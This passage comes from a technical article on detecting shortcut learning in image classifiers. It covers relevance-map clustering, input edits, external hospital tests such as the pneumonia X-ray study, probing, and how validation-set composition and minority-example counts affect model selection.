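3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. If the maps formed completely separate clusters, $L$ would have one zero eigenvalue for each, so a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump suggest how many clusters there are.
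4. Use each image's entries in these eigenvectors as its coordinates, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on them.
5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster and judge whether the model is using something legitimate.

For the older horse classifier, SpRAy found four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in portrait pictures, and a tag in landscape pictures. The tag forms two clusters because it appears in a different place in each format, so the number of clusters doesn't equal the number of shortcuts.

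SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of their photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, which is good evidence that the clustering helps.

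SpRAy doesn't require group labels or a shortcut that someone already suspects, but it works best when the shortcut and the object are in different parts of the image. A colour cast or a texture covers the same pixels as the object, so the relevance map can look the same whether the model used the shortcut or the object. Delzer and Bender recommend computing relevance in a deeper layer, where the network may represent the two separately. But people can't read those maps as pictures, so they have to work out what a cluster means from the images alone.

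SpRAy's other weakness is that it can miss rare strategies. Suppose the model treats only three pictures in a class differently, and each map is linked to its ten nearest neighbours. Each of the three maps then has at least eight links to maps of ordinary pictures, which pull it into a larger cluster. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts, and report that it struggled when the features were complex or the groups severely imbalanced. A team most needs help in those conditions, because it can't find enough minority examples by hand either.

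### Several shortcut patterns and their error rates

In August 2026, Achara and colleagues published a method that clusters the attribution maps of all test images, whether the model got them right or wrong, and then checks how often the model is wrong in each cluster. The user must first name a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, because the method compares the audited model with two others of the same design. A reference model learns the same task from roughly group-balanced data, and the other model learns to predict the suspected attribute.

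For each image they divide the three attribution maps into a grid and rank the squares. Call the ranked maps $u$ for the audited model, $v$ for the attribute model and $w$ for the reference model, and write $r_{u|w}$ for what is left of $u$ after a linear fit on $w$. They then calculate two correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}),\qquad \rho_{\text{task}}=\operatorname{corr}(r_{u|v},\,r_{w|v}).$$

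The first correlation is high when the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's map in ways the reference model doesn't explain. The second is high when the audited model's map resembles the reference model's map in ways the attribute doesn't explain. Each correlation is a sum of contributions from the squares, so every image gets a shortcut map from the first and a task map from the second. An algorithm then describes each pair of maps as a blend of eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups.

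The researchers skewed the training data of five datasets so that the attribute agreed with the label in 80% to 98% of examples. Besides CelebA, CheXpert and a rebuilt Waterbirds, they used Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue samples, with the medical centre as the shortcut) and ISIC2019 (melanoma, with the source of the image as the shortcut). They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of a balanced test set, used those rates to rank the images in the other half, and measured the share of errors that fell in the top 20%. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the errors. They repeated this with four ResNet-50s and four vision transformers (ViTs), each trained independently.

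| Dataset | Errors found, ViT | Errors found, ResNet | Images shared between models, ViT | Images shared between models, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5% | 59.3% | 40% | 41% |
| CheXpert | 57.1% | 40.2% | 53% | 39% |
| Waterbirds | 48.1% | 73.8% | 29% | 48% |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4% | 46.2% | 32% | 31% |
| ISIC2019 | 40.2% | 31.5% | 38% | 26% |

The Waterbirds ResNet gets 10.9% of images wrong, or about 55 in a half containing 500 images. A reviewer who checks the 100 highest-ranked images would find about 40 of these errors, compared with 11 in a random 100. The last two columns give the overlap between the images selected for two independently trained models. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by 20%, so the choice of images is only moderately stable, and for the ISIC2019 ResNet it's barely better than chance. The patterns are more stable. Retraining either comparison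 model produced patterns almost identical to the old ones, with similarities of 0.94 or more, where 1 is a perfect match.

The grouping isn't needed just to find errors, since ranking images by low $\rho_{\text{task}}$ alone found more of them than the grouping did in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and model. Ranking by high $\rho_{\text{shortcut}}$ did much worse, finding between 17% and 37% of errors. A map that doesn't resemble the reference model's is therefore a better warning sign than one that resembles the attribute model's. The groups do help describe possible shortcuts. One CheXpert pattern lay around the breast shadow instead of the lungs, which suggests how the network could have used the patient's sex to predict fluid around the lungs. For teams with no particular attribute in mind, Achara and colleagues propose using slice discovery to suggest attributes and then running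 their method on each.

### Changing the input

An attribution map suggests that a model relies on a feature, and changing the feature tests whether it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, which made the older classifier much less confident and left the neural network's output almost unchanged. They also pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Similarly, someone who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background can paste the bird onto a different background.

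The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of edited images for which the prediction changes. A high flip rate is strong evidence of a shortcut, provided that the edit leaves the label correct. A low one is weak evidence against it, because other features can outvote the one that changed. Suppose a model adds up evidence for "waterbird" from the bird (1.0), the background (1.5) and a photographer's mark found on most waterbird pictures (1.2). Each counts as negative when it points the other way. (The numbers are invented.)

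| Edit to a waterbird on water, with the mark | Log-odds | Probability of waterbird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 98% | waterbird |
| Swap the background | 0.7 | 67% | waterbird |
| Remove the mark | 1.3 | 79% | waterbird |
| Both | −1.7 | 15% | landbird |

Neither edit alone changes the prediction, so both shortcuts have a flip rate of zero, although each influences the output more than the bird does. Testing combinations of edits would reveal them, but ten suspected shortcuts have 1,023 possible combinations. Measuring the change in log-odds reveals both without combined edits, because the log-odds fall by 3.0 after one edit and 2.4 after the other. Log-odds are a better measure than probabilities, which hardly change when the model is very confident. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%.

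The score is so sensitive that almost any edit shifts it a little. A tester therefore needs a control edit that disturbs the image as much but leaves the shortcut in place, such as replacing one lake with another. The evidence that the network uses the shortcut is the difference between the shift from removing it and the shift from the control edit, averaged over many images.

Achara and colleagues ran a test of this kind by masking an eighth of each image. For the Waterbirds ResNet, masking the squares with the highest task contribution lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, and masking random squares lowered it by 8.7. Masking the squares with the highest shortcut contribution raised it by 1.3, even though the network clearly relied on the background: its accuracy differed by 24 points between its best and worst groups, compared with 3 points for the reference model. The researchers mention redundancy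 as one possible reason for such weak effects, and a background fills much more than an eighth of a photograph, so much of it stays visible. Overall accuracy can also hide changes, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out.

When parts of an image are masked, some of any drop in accuracy may come from the holes themselves and not from the missing content, because images full of small holes are unlike anything in the training data. Random masking lowered the accuracy of the Camelyon17 ResNet by about 24 points with a finer grid, compared with about 6 with the coarser grid.

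All these edits require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. A counterfactual explainer can suggest one. It uses a generative image model to search for a small, realistic change that flips the prediction, and a person then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender give the example of a network trained to recognise smiles in photographs whose watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. One counterfactual turned the mouth into a smile, while another left the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder, which pointed to the shortcut. The explainer they use, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, blocks each direction of change once it has used it, so the next counterfactual has to alter something else. This should help when there are several shortcuts. Without a good generative model, the search may find an adversarial example, a faint noise-like pattern that flips the prediction without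 showing a person what the network relies on.

### Testing at another hospital

Data from a new site can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to edit. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe, and reported it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and kept the Indiana data for testing.

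The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Test on NIH | Test on Mount Sinai | Test on both | Test on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

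The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set but no more than 0.805 within either hospital. Most of the difference comes from comparing patients across hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays did. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore has an AUC of about $(1+0.92-0.20)/2=0.86$, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

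Held-out data from the same hospitals did not reveal the shortcut. The researchers followed standard practice and stopped training when the loss on validation data from those hospitals stopped improving, but recognising the hospital also lowered that loss.

To test the explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

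| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the same hospitals, but it did no better at Indiana. This is the study's strongest evidence, because the experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease. The scores at Indiana seem to fall as the imbalance grows, but that decline is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last row.

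A drop in performance at a new site can have causes other than a shortcut. Indiana's patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A model with a large drop can also outperform the others at the new site. In the first comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the biggest drop and the highest score at Indiana.

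An external test can't reveal a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who need the diagnosis most. Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient portable X-rays from emergency-department ones with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

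### Encoding a feature and using it

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal token that technicians place on the patient was an especially strong clue. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so removing only the token could easily leave a pneumonia model's prediction unchanged. This experiment shows only that X-rays contain information about the hospital. The evidence that the pneumonia network used this information comes from the five training sets.

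The same distinction applies inside a network. A probe is a simple model that tries to predict an attribute from a network's internal values. If it succeeds, the network encodes that attribute. According to *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, probes can often recover sensitive attributes. But the network's output may not depend on them. Suppose the last hidden layer has two values, one for signs of disease and one for age, and the output layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can read the age value perfectly, but changing that value doesn't affect the diagnosis.

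Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a test of whether a network uses a shortcut. They trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH X-rays and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. By changing the strength and sign of the training signal from this output, they made the shared layers encode age more strongly or more weakly. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

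For each model, the researchers measured how well a probe could predict age, as an average error in years. Always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4. They also measured unfairness, meaning how steeply the model's rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If models that encode age more strongly are also consistently less fair, the researchers conclude that the models use age as a shortcut. A larger probe error means weaker encoding, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation between probe error and unfairness.

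| Training data | Correlation | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data (11 years older) | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age-balanced data | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin photographs (patients with acne 19 years younger) | −0.177 | 0.075 |

Some models trained on balanced data and some trained on biased data encoded age about equally well, with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Among these, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data. A probe alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

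The acne model encoded age, and its performance varied even more steeply with age than that of the biased effusion models. Brown and colleagues nevertheless found no significant sign of a shortcut, and suggest other possible causes for the variation, such as acne looking different in older patients or poorer labels for some groups. Their conclusion is less secure than the table may suggest, because the acne correlation is nearly as large as the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, though only the effusion correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 level. They also note that the test detects whether a shortcut is present, not how strong it is.

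Their definition of a shortcut is also narrower than the usual one. Age can be a legitimate clue to disease, so they count its influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The test requires the attribute to be recorded for every patient and, in this version, 125 training runs per attribute, so it is suited to confirming suspected shortcuts rather than finding new ones. Once a team has confirmed a shortcut, it can build validation data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

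## Composing a validation set that exposes a shortcut

How much a validation set can reveal about a shortcut depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label in that set. In the earlier example, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%. The trained model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy on any validation set equals the shortcut's agreement rate in that set. A model that uses only the core feature scores 90% regardless of how often the shortcut is right. The core-only model therefore has the higher validation accuracy only when the shortcut agrees with the label in less than 90% of the validation examples.

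### Four compositions

Besides in-distribution and group-balanced validation sets, developers can use data from a new environment, such as another hospital, or a reversed set, in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label as often as it predicts the right one in training. The table shows how three models would score. The last model has learned the shortcut backwards, so it predicts "landbird" when the background is water.

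| Validation set | Shortcut agrees with label | Follows the shortcut | Uses only the core feature | Uses the shortcut backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 95% | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Group-balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| New environment | unknown, say 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% | 95% |

The in-distribution validation set ranks the shortcut-following model first, and a larger one would only make that ranking more certain. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SpurBreast* with MRI scans of breast cancer patients. In both the training and the validation data, all image slices with a tumour came from scanners with one magnetic field strength, and all slices without a tumour came from scanners with another. They searched 36 combinations of settings and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy. A ResNet-50 chosen this way scored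 99% on 3,576 validation images but 52% on test images without the correlation. Ten repeats with different patients gave similar results.

A ResNet-50 trained on data from the same number of patients, but without the correlation, scored 75% on its own validation set and 77% on the test images. So the model with the much lower validation score was the better one. No metric could have exposed the shortcut on the first validation set, because it contained no images from the minority groups.

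A network doesn't always use a correlation in the data. When Won and colleagues linked tumours to the type of surgery planned instead of to field strength, the ResNet-50 scored 70% in validation and 74% on the test images. The correlation was just as strong, but the network apparently couldn't detect it from the scans.

A model can't raise its score on a group-balanced set by using the shortcut in either direction. But the set's makers have to know which shortcut to balance. If they put half the waterbirds on land but leave a photographer's mark on most of the waterbird pictures, a model that relies on the mark will still score well.

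The reversed set separates the shortcut-following model from the core-only model by 85 points, compared with 40 on the balanced set, so it can expose the shortcut with fewer examples. But the backwards model scores higher on it than the core-only model does. For this reason, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which trains models on human preferences between pairs of answers, uses both kinds of set. It uses reversed data to measure accuracy when the training correlations flip, and data without the correlation to check whether the method has removed the shortcut or only reversed it. Too strong a correction, such as giving minority examples far too much weight, could produce a backwards model, so a reversed set is a poor basis for choosing the correction's strength.

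Data from a new environment can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of, as long as the shortcut works less well there. If the shortcut agreed with the label 93% of the time in the new environment, the model that relies on it would still be selected. Patients and equipment may also differ, as at the Indiana hospitals in the pneumonia study, so a low score alone doesn't identify a shortcut.

### How much of the set must break the correlation

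A developer may be able to break the correlation in only part of the validation set, for example by pasting some of the birds onto random backgrounds. Suppose the shortcut is random in a share $m$ of the set and keeps its 95% agreement in the rest. The shortcut-following model then has an accuracy, in percent, of

$$95(1-m)+50m=95-45m.$$

The shortcut model's expected accuracy falls to 90%, equal to the core-only model's, when a fraction $m=1/9$ of the validation set has random backgrounds. In a set of 900 photographs, the core-only model comes out ahead once more than 100 have random backgrounds. Reversing a photograph's background lowers the shortcut model's expected accuracy on it by 90 points instead of 45, so just over 1/18 of the set would be enough.

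For a shortcut with accuracy $s$ in training and a core feature with accuracy $c$, the break-even share is

$$m^*=\frac{s-c}{s-0.5}.$$

If the core feature predicts the correct label only 80% of the time, a third of the validation set would need random backgrounds for the better model to score higher. The harder the real task is, the more of the validation data a developer has to change.

A share of randomised backgrounds just above the break-even point isn't enough, because chance can reverse a small difference in accuracy. With $m=0.2$, the shortcut-following model scores 86%, four points below the core-only model. On 200 validation examples, it would still score higher by chance about 11% of the time. With every background randomised, the gap is 40 points, and a few dozen examples would usually reveal it.

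If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as it does in Waterbirds, the formula gives a negative share, so in principle an in-distribution set would be enough. But trained networks aren't perfect, and the more robust of two networks often has slightly lower average accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group test accuracy from standard training. A method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, combined with a strong penalty on large weights, got 93.5% and 86.7%. Selecting by average accuracy on in-distribution data would favour standard training by 1.3 points, although the other model is more than twice as accurate on the worst group.

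### Selection needs a robust candidate

Even a perfectly composed validation set can only rank models that have already been trained. If every candidate follows the shortcut, they all score about 50% on a group-balanced set, and the highest-scoring one ranks first by luck.

An experiment with hospital records shows how better validation data can help and the limits of that help. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used data on 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained on patients from three regions, tested on a fourth, and kept the 1,846 patients whose hospital had no recorded region as a separate validation environment.

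They then added an artificial shortcut, a copy of the label with some errors. In the strongest version, the copy was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation environment and only 10% in the test region. For each way of choosing a model, they trained networks with ten random settings, picked the best by validation AUC, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The table gives the average test AUC for standard training, which was about 0.87 to 0.88 without an added shortcut.

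| How often the copied label is right in the three training regions | Chosen on held-out patients from the training regions | Chosen on the validation environment |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

In the first row, the validation environment more than doubled the AUC, so some of the ten settings must have produced networks that relied less on the copied label. In the second row it made almost no difference, although there was plenty of room for improvement. This is probably because all ten networks relied on the copied label about equally. In the third row, the copied label was no use on average in training, so there was no problem to fix.

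Zhang and colleagues also tested a different shortcut by adding noise to each patient's recorded weight so that the weight became a strong clue to the outcome. In the most misleading version, selecting a model with the validation environment raised the test AUC from 0.209 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. A team in this position needs different training data or a different training method, because it has no good model to select.

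### An experiment with two minority images per group

The main experiment on scarce validation data comes from Delzer and Bender, who wanted to imitate fields such as medicine, where labelled images are few and the validation data has the same bias as the training data. They built small versions of four image datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images:

- In Squares, the task is to say whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
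- In CelebA Smiling, the task is to recognise a smile, and the shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- CelebA Blond is the familiar hair-colour task, with gender as the shortcut.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue samples, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.

Each dataset has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images in both the training and validation sets, and each of the two minority groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is uninformative in one class and has a 98% bias in the other, so there is only one minority group, also with 8 training images and 2 validation images.

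A fifth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the network must sort by stage of growth. Size is a natural shortcut because most growing follicles are large. The researchers used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept the natural mix of images.

For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 for up to 300 passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. The test sets for Squares, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17 were much larger and balanced across groups, with at least 400 images per group. The table shows how these networks did before any attempt to correct them.

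| Dataset | Validation, average | Validation, worst group | Test, mean of the groups | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 0% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 0% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 50% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 50% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
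| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 50% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 54.2% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

(For asymmetric Camelyon17 the paper prints a worst-group validation accuracy of 0.5%. Two images can give only 0%, 50% or 100%, and only 50% fits the other figures.)

On symmetric Squares, the selected network had an average validation accuracy of 97.5% and a worst-group test accuracy of 1.8%. The validation figures imply that it misclassified five of 200 images, including all four minority images. A rule that used only the background would have scored 98%, so the selection score could hardly be used to tell this network from one that ignored the red square. A perfect network would have scored only 2.5 points higher than the selected one.

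The averages for the asymmetric versions are harder to interpret. The shortcut alone gives 74% accuracy, so the 77.5% on asymmetric Smiling looks mediocre rather than suspicious, even though the network misclassified 99% of the minority test images. Gender was a less damaging shortcut than the watermark or the background brightness. Delzer and Bender attribute this to its complexity, since a network has to combine many facial details to recognise it. Training accuracy did not help detect the shortcuts, because seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly.

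Checking each group separately would have revealed the failures on Squares, where the network misclassified all four minority images. But accuracy on only two images from a group can also mislead. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network classified both validation images from one minority group correctly. If it was nearly perfect on the majority groups, the test figures imply that it classified only about 12% of new images from that minority group correctly.

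Having so few minority images in the validation set caused more trouble when the researchers tried to correct the networks and had to choose among many settings. They ranked most of the corrected models by the mean of the four group accuracies, so a single minority validation image could move the score by 12.5 points, while a majority image in the symmetric data moved it by about a quarter of a point. One correction method removes the shortcut's direction from the values in a chosen layer. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the validation score was highest when they applied this method near the start of the network, but the test score was highest when they applied it in the middle. On Follicles, the version they selected had a mean test accuracy of 76.6% over the four groups, while one that differed only in how it estimated the shortcut's direction reached 81.1%.

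Wrong group labels made the selection even less reliable. When the researchers got the labels for symmetric CelebA Smiling by clustering relevance maps, the validation ranking of the 20 best candidates from another correction method was only weakly related to their test scores. The candidate ranked 12th generalised about as well as the best model chosen with correct labels, so selecting by validation score missed a good candidate.

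### How many minority examples are enough

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ independent examples from that group has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Measured accuracy falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, except when $n$ is very small. For a true accuracy of 80%, the formula gives the following values.

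| Minority validation examples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points |
| 14 | 11 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 400 | 2 points |

If a validation set has two examples from a minority group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a robust model classifies 80% of the group correctly and a model that follows the shortcut classifies 20% correctly. The robust model has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two examples wrong. The shortcut-following model has a 4% chance of getting both right, but if a developer trains 16 such models independently, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them does.

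Comparing two models takes more examples than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. A developer needs about 100 minority-group examples for the gap between 80% and 90% accuracy to equal two standard errors, and about 460 for the gap between 80% and 85%. These figures assume the two models' errors are independent. If the models tend to fail on the same images, the developer can compare them image by image and needs fewer examples.

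An in-distribution validation set has to be very large to contain 100 examples of a rare group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so a validation set with the same mix would need around 8,600 photographs, nearly twice as many as the training set, to include 100 of them.

The number of candidates matters as well. Suppose a developer trains 16 models that all have a true accuracy of 80% on the minority group, and picks the one that does best on 50 minority validation examples. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best model's score will therefore be too high by about

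$$1.77\times5.7\approx10\text{ points},$$

and it will look like a 90% model. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of images gives 9.4 points.) The choice does no harm here, since the models are equally good, but the reported score is wrong. When the candidates do differ, the same luck can put a worse one first.

Real candidates make overlapping mistakes, so the exaggeration will usually be smaller than this, but searching more settings increases it. This is consistent with Delzer and Bender's results, in which unreliable selection most hurt the methods with long lists of settings. Methods with few settings gave a poor model fewer chances to fit the minority images by accident.

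### What to do when minority examples are scarce

Giving the few minority examples more weight balances the groups' influence on the score, but the standard error still depends on how many minority examples there are. Discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size doesn't help either, because a set like the ones above, with two images in its smallest group, would shrink from 200 images to eight or fewer.

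One option is to move minority examples from the training set to the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The standard split puts about 90% of the examples in the training set and 5% each in the validation and test sets. To measure accuracy on rare groups, they reshuffled the data into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Estimating from the training counts, this puts about 600 examples from the smallest group in the validation set, compared with roughly 160 under the standard split. The drawback is a much smaller training set. This was acceptable for MultiNLI because 1,521 examples of that group remained for training, but it wouldn't be for a team with eight minority training images. Moving four of them would reduce the standard error at 80% accuracy from 28 to 16 points, but would halve the number of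 minority examples the model could learn from.

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation. The developer divides the data into five parts, trains five models on four parts each, and tests each model on the remaining part. All ten minority images then contribute to the validation score, which lowers the standard error to 13 points. But comparing 16 settings now takes 80 training runs, and the score measures the settings rather than any one model. The developer still has to train a final model with the chosen settings, and that model may perform better or worse than the five. On Waterbirds, changing only the random seed moved worst-group accuracy by several points.

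Collecting more minority examples helps most, but it is usually the most work. If they make up 1% of the data, a team has to label about 100 random images to find each one, or about 9,800 to get from 2 to 100. A team that already knows the shortcut can search for such examples directly, which takes far less labelling. It should use more than one source, because if all the new pictures of waterbirds on land came from a single zoo, the score would measure how well the model recognises the birds at that zoo.

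Some teams may be able to generate the missing images. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) sorts the training images of each class into clusters of similar pictures, fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters, and, after merging near-duplicates, produces the same number of new images for each cluster. The paper calls the result a balanced validation set, but uses it to refit the network's final layer, not to rank models. The method doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but the clusters may capture pose or lighting instead of the shortcut. Each new image also takes its label from the prompt, and the generator may not have drawn what the prompt asked for, so a developer would have to check the images before using them to rank models.

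The remaining option is a validation environment of intermediate correlation, where the shortcut works less well than in training. It needn't match the place where the model will be used. The intensive-care data included such an environment, and using it to choose models helped greatly with the strongest copied label. The gains were smaller in a more realistic test, for which Zhang and colleagues removed patients from the data so that sex predicted death. After the removal, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died in the Midwestern part of the training data, compared with 30% of both in the validation environment, and 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the test region. Choosing models by their performance in the validation environment raised the test AUC of standard training from 0.652 to 0.689 when the network received the patient's sex as an input, and from 0.766 to 0.778 when it didn't.

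A team that reserves an intermediate environment for validation can't train on it, and may gain nothing from reserving it. On the original intensive-care data and two chest X-ray tasks, none with an added shortcut, standard training did slightly worse (by 0.008 to 0.021) when the researchers chose models on the separate environment than when they used held-out data from the training environments. An intermediate environment is therefore most useful when a team already has evidence of a strong shortcut.

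### What the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets contain

The two most widely used image benchmarks have very different validation sets. The Waterbirds set has balanced backgrounds, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so it isn't fully group-balanced. If its 1,199 pictures have the same share of each kind of bird as the training data, about 140 show waterbirds on land, compared with about 14 if backgrounds were also distributed as in the training set.

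This composition makes even average accuracy sensitive to the shortcut. That average would differ between the invented bird classifier from the beginning, which got only 25% of waterbirds on land right, and a model that gets 93% of every group right.

| Validation set | Shortcut-reliant model | Model with 93% in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training data | 95.4% | 93% |
| Backgrounds balanced, as in Waterbirds | 71% | 93% |

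Selecting a model by average accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set uses no group labels. It still benefits from knowledge of the groups, because building that set required controlling the backgrounds.

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used the official split, which is not balanced by hair colour and gender. It leaves 39,829 images for validation and testing together. If half of these are in the validation set, and the mix of hair colour and gender is similar to that in the training set, the validation set contains around 170 blond men. That is enough to measure accuracy on blond men to within a few percentage points, but far too few to noticeably affect average accuracy.

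Published scores on CelebA depend heavily on whether the researchers used group labels to select the model. Luo and colleagues list results for two methods that infer the difficult training examples from a model's behaviour. Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% when researchers select the model using validation group labels and 40.6% when they don't. The figures for Learning from Failure are 77.2% and 24.4%. Neither method uses group labels to fit the network, so the whole difference in worst-group accuracy comes from selection. For each method, the table lists the same average accuracy in both cases, which is unlikely for differently chosen models, so those averages may be a copying error.

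Puli and colleagues found that, with standard training, selecting a model without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.3 points on CelebA but only 1.7 on Waterbirds. The difference in composition may also explain this gap.

Even with group labels, neither validation set is large enough to reliably distinguish models with similar worst-group accuracy. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error for the smallest group is about 3.4 points with 140 examples and 3.1 with 170. The best of 16 equally good and independent models would look five or six points better than it is, so the worst-group accuracy to report is the test set's.

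## Choosing the score that selects the model

Even with a good validation set, a developer has to choose a score for ranking the candidate models. The usual scores all use the same model outputs, but they differ in how much weight they give minority groups and which labels they require.

| Score | Meaning | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | share of all examples the model gets right | class |
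| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | chance that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one | class |
| Balanced accuracy | accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes | class |
| Worst-class accuracy | accuracy on the class where the model does worst | class |
| Worst-group accuracy | accuracy on the group where the model does worst | class and group |
| Worst accuracy over inferred groups | the same, but an algorithm guesses the groups | class |

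The invented bird classifier gets only 25% of waterbirds on land right, while a second model gets 93% of every group right. On 1,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, they score as follows.

| Score | Shortcut-reliant model | Model with 93% in every group |
|---|---|---|
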